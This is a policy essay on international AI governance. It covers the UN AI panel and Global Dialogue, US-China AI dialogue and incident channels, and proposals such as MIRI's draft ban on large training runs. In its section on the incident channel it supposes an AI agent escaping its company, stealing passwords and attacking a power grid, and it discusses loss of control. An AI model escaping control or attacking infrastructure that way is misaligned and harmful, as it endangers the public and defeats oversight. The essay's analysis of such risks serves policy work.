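In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI, modelled on existing bodies for climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, but excluded military uses of AI.

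#### The scientific panel

The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Like the IPCC, the panel describes the evidence without telling governments what to do. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its work.

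The two bodies differ in how much control governments have. The IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each major report line by line, so they can't easily dismiss the result. But the process is slow, and the latest full set of reports took from 2015 to 2023. The AI panel reports every year, which suits its subject better. Its first report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, an eight-year cycle would span more than 13 doublings.

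The AI panel also has less evidence to work with, because much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside companies, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves. The panel's first report acknowledges that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, and governments signed the climate convention two years later. An AI panel that had to wait for that much agreement could be useful for slow harms, such as job losses, but too late to help prevent a loss of control over AI.

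#### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The meeting produced a summary by the two ambassadors who chaired it, but no binding rules. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions.

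Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, data and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. This should concern anyone hoping that the forum will restrict superintelligence, since many of the governments came mainly to get more AI. Their demand for help could also be the basis of a bargain, as in the climate talks, where poorer countries wanted money in return for cutting emissions.

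Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. It describes technical work among the other countries as more promising, such as agreeing on shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that officials in other countries can read. Costa Rica suggested completing a basic version by 2027. This would be a modest achievement, but the lack of common units and definitions is one of the main obstacles to an AI version of the Paris Agreement.

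#### The American objection

The United States sent a working-level official to Geneva. It has objected to international governance of AI since at least September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance." CSIS reports that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation." The administration thinks international rules would slow innovation and give China more influence, and it would prefer that other countries adopt American technology and standards.

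The worry about Chinese influence is reasonable, but the United States probably increases that influence by staying out of the UN process. China has supported the process, which CSIS interprets as a way to blunt the American lead and win goodwill. China gives up little by doing so as long as the process sets no limits on Chinese companies, so its support doesn't show that it would accept such limits.

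Each country is also building its own group. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, has 24 signatories. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization has 29, none of them Western. Some experts Tanner and colleagues consulted feared that the two groups would deepen the division.

Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that in September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre, who heads a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI companies, halt recursive self-improvement and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. A country could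 pass these laws without a treaty, but a ban on recursive self-improvement in Finland would have little effect on companies in California or China.

#### Autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum that Aguirre's institute co-sponsored called on states to begin negotiating a legally binding agreement. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

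These talks are taking place under the same convention in which states failed to open negotiations on cluster munitions in 2006. If these talks also fail, willing states could follow Norway's example and negotiate a treaty outside the convention, but probably without the countries whose armies are most likely to use the weapons.

The great powers seem more comfortable with UN work that sets no rules. The UN's disarmament institute opened a centre on AI and security in the summer of 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre is launching a forum on military AI and drafting voluntary guidelines for industry.

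### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China announced a new AI dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Teams from both countries discussed AI in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

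After that visit, each government published its own account of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match closely. The countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November or earlier, and would set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese called it the AI Dialogue. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't commit either country to discussing superintelligence.

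This was a change of tone from earlier that month, when Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help America.

#### The comparison with the hotline

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone." The original hotline was a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a short memorandum, with an annex specifying the circuits and equipment, and the link opened ten weeks later. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain what their warships in the Mediterranean were doing.

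The AI channel was at an earlier stage in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

The superpowers also took time to fill that gap. The 1963 memorandum didn't oblige either side to send a message. They didn't promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could cause a nuclear detonation. An AI equivalent might cover any agent that breaks into systems in the other country, or any theft of a frontier model's weights.

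If an American company's AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might suspect the American military. A message blaming an escaped commercial system could prevent retaliation, but an attacker would send the same message, so it would prove little on its own. It would be more convincing if it included information that an attacker would want to hide, such as the passwords the agent had stolen and instructions for blocking it. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what to share, so that they don't have to negotiate it during an attack.

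A warning call between governments also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In an AI incident, unlike a missile launch, a government would have to learn of the problem from a company before it could warn the other government.

#### The Shenzhen meeting

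Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

The Chinese account is different. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should cooperate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." It presents this as Xi's view, not a joint commitment, and doesn't mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails," but, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI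 at Third Summit* (2026), he said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

| Item | Who has stated it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing | Any duty to act on the results |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Which incidents count and what to report |
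| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's foreign ministry, in writing | A signed text |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | A matching Chinese statement, and a definition |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Any content |

The top two rows list agreements, though limited ones. The bottom two may reflect a real understanding between the leaders, but neither government could hold the other to them. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

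Bessent's wording is also vague. He once said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and another time that this applied to major operations. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. The word "involved" is also unclear, since an officer who approves 300 targets an hour is involved in each decision for only 12 seconds. Inspectors would struggle to check even a precise rule, because an army could remove the human approval step by changing its software.

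### Proposals to pause or prohibit superintelligence

Some people want a treaty that goes much further than a dialogue. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot." In 2023 he and two co-authors proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's plan for atomic energy and has the same main difficulty, that the leading country would have to hand over its lead. It would also put a great deal of power in one laboratory.

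Bernie Sanders's model is a summit between two leaders. His example, the INF Treaty, is more discouraging than he suggests, because it took six years. Talks began in 1981, and the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but the deal collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine American research on missile defence to the laboratory and Reagan refused. A few months later Gorbachev agreed to deal with intermediate-range missiles separately, which made the treaty possible.

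Sanders's proposal depends on a ban on superintelligence, which would limit research. Reagan refused that kind of restriction at Reykjavik, which suggests that even leaders who badly want a deal may not accept limits on work they believe will protect their country. The summit also suggests that a narrower agreement is worth trying for if the larger proposal fails.

The most detailed plan is a draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It takes numerical limits and mutual inspection from the missile treaties, and the tracking of materials from nuclear safeguards. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the most popular threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

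On the assumptions used earlier for training runs, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the limit. But if training efficiency improved tenfold a year, after two years the same chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in 18 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make small clusters more dangerous. The ban makes the plan consistent, but it is the hardest part to enforce, because a better training method can be short enough to write on a whiteboard.

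#### The main objections

One objection is that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. MIRI's proposal would avoid this problem by banning large training runs instead, though that would include many harmless ones. Diplomats have also banned weapons before armies used them widely. In 1995 the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibited lasers designed to blind people. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, whereas companies and governments are investing enormous sums hoping to build something close to superintelligence.

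Cheating is a bigger concern. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its secret germ-weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, so the case is a strong warning against a bare promise not to build superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against MIRI's draft, which relies heavily on verification, though most of the necessary methods are still unproven.

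Critics also say that a ban would sacrifice enormous benefits because of a danger that may not exist. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI, but this only partly answers the objection, since the largest benefits might come from systems that nobody has built. The ban would last until development could continue safely, so someone would have to decide when that was. If every member had to agree, the most cautious government could keep the ban in place forever, but if any member could leave once it felt confident, the most optimistic government would end it.

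Supporters have a better reply to governments that think disaster is unlikely. In the earlier example of a race between two states, each would rather both held back than both raced once the risk of losing control exceeds about 0.5%. With those payoffs, a government could want a reliable ban even if it were far less pessimistic than MIRI. It is harder to convince a government that its rival would comply.

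For now, politics is the largest obstacle. MIRI acknowledged that there wasn't enough political will for its draft, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that this hasn't changed in Washington. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warnings about regulation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Xi's words are closer to what the campaigners want, but he has not publicly offered to limit Chinese training runs.

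### Could a deal between two powers become a UN treaty?

Several nuclear agreements began with a few states and then spread. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of the 1963 test ban in Moscow in less than two weeks. They then opened it to all states, and more than a hundred signed within months. France and China refused to sign. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

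The United States and the Soviet Union could write the first draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together, but they had to make concessions to get other states to sign it. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states insisted on changes, including a promise to pursue disarmament.

In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to join the INF Treaty, but none did. Most of China's missiles were of the kinds the treaty banned, so by joining, China would have given up the core of its arsenal for a treaty it had no part in writing.

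Most countries gave up little under the 1963 test ban, since few could test a bomb anyway. Most would also give up little at present under a limit on very large training runs. Exceptions would include France, which has an ambitious AI company, and the Gulf states, which are building large data centres. They might need to be offered a share of computing power or guaranteed access to models.

If the United States and China accepted the same limit they asked of everyone else, the treaty would avoid a permanent division like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which has caused so much resentment under the NPT. The two countries would still have the best existing AI models. Other countries could resent that and still prefer the treaty to a race in which they have no say and fall further behind every year.

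A duty to report AI incidents may be the easiest part of a deal between Washington and Beijing to extend to other countries. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention requiring a state that has a nuclear accident to notify any country it might affect. They agreed quickly, even in a forum open to nearly every state, because the accident had frightened governments and the convention required them to share information rather than limit their nuclear activities.

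The United States and China could similarly define AI incidents for their own channel, then offer the definitions to everyone at the UN session in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that experts doubted the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. A duty to notify would not create the central control that Kratsios rejected. It would have given Australia a right to hear about the Medicare breach as soon as Washington knew, though Washington would still have needed OpenAI to report it.
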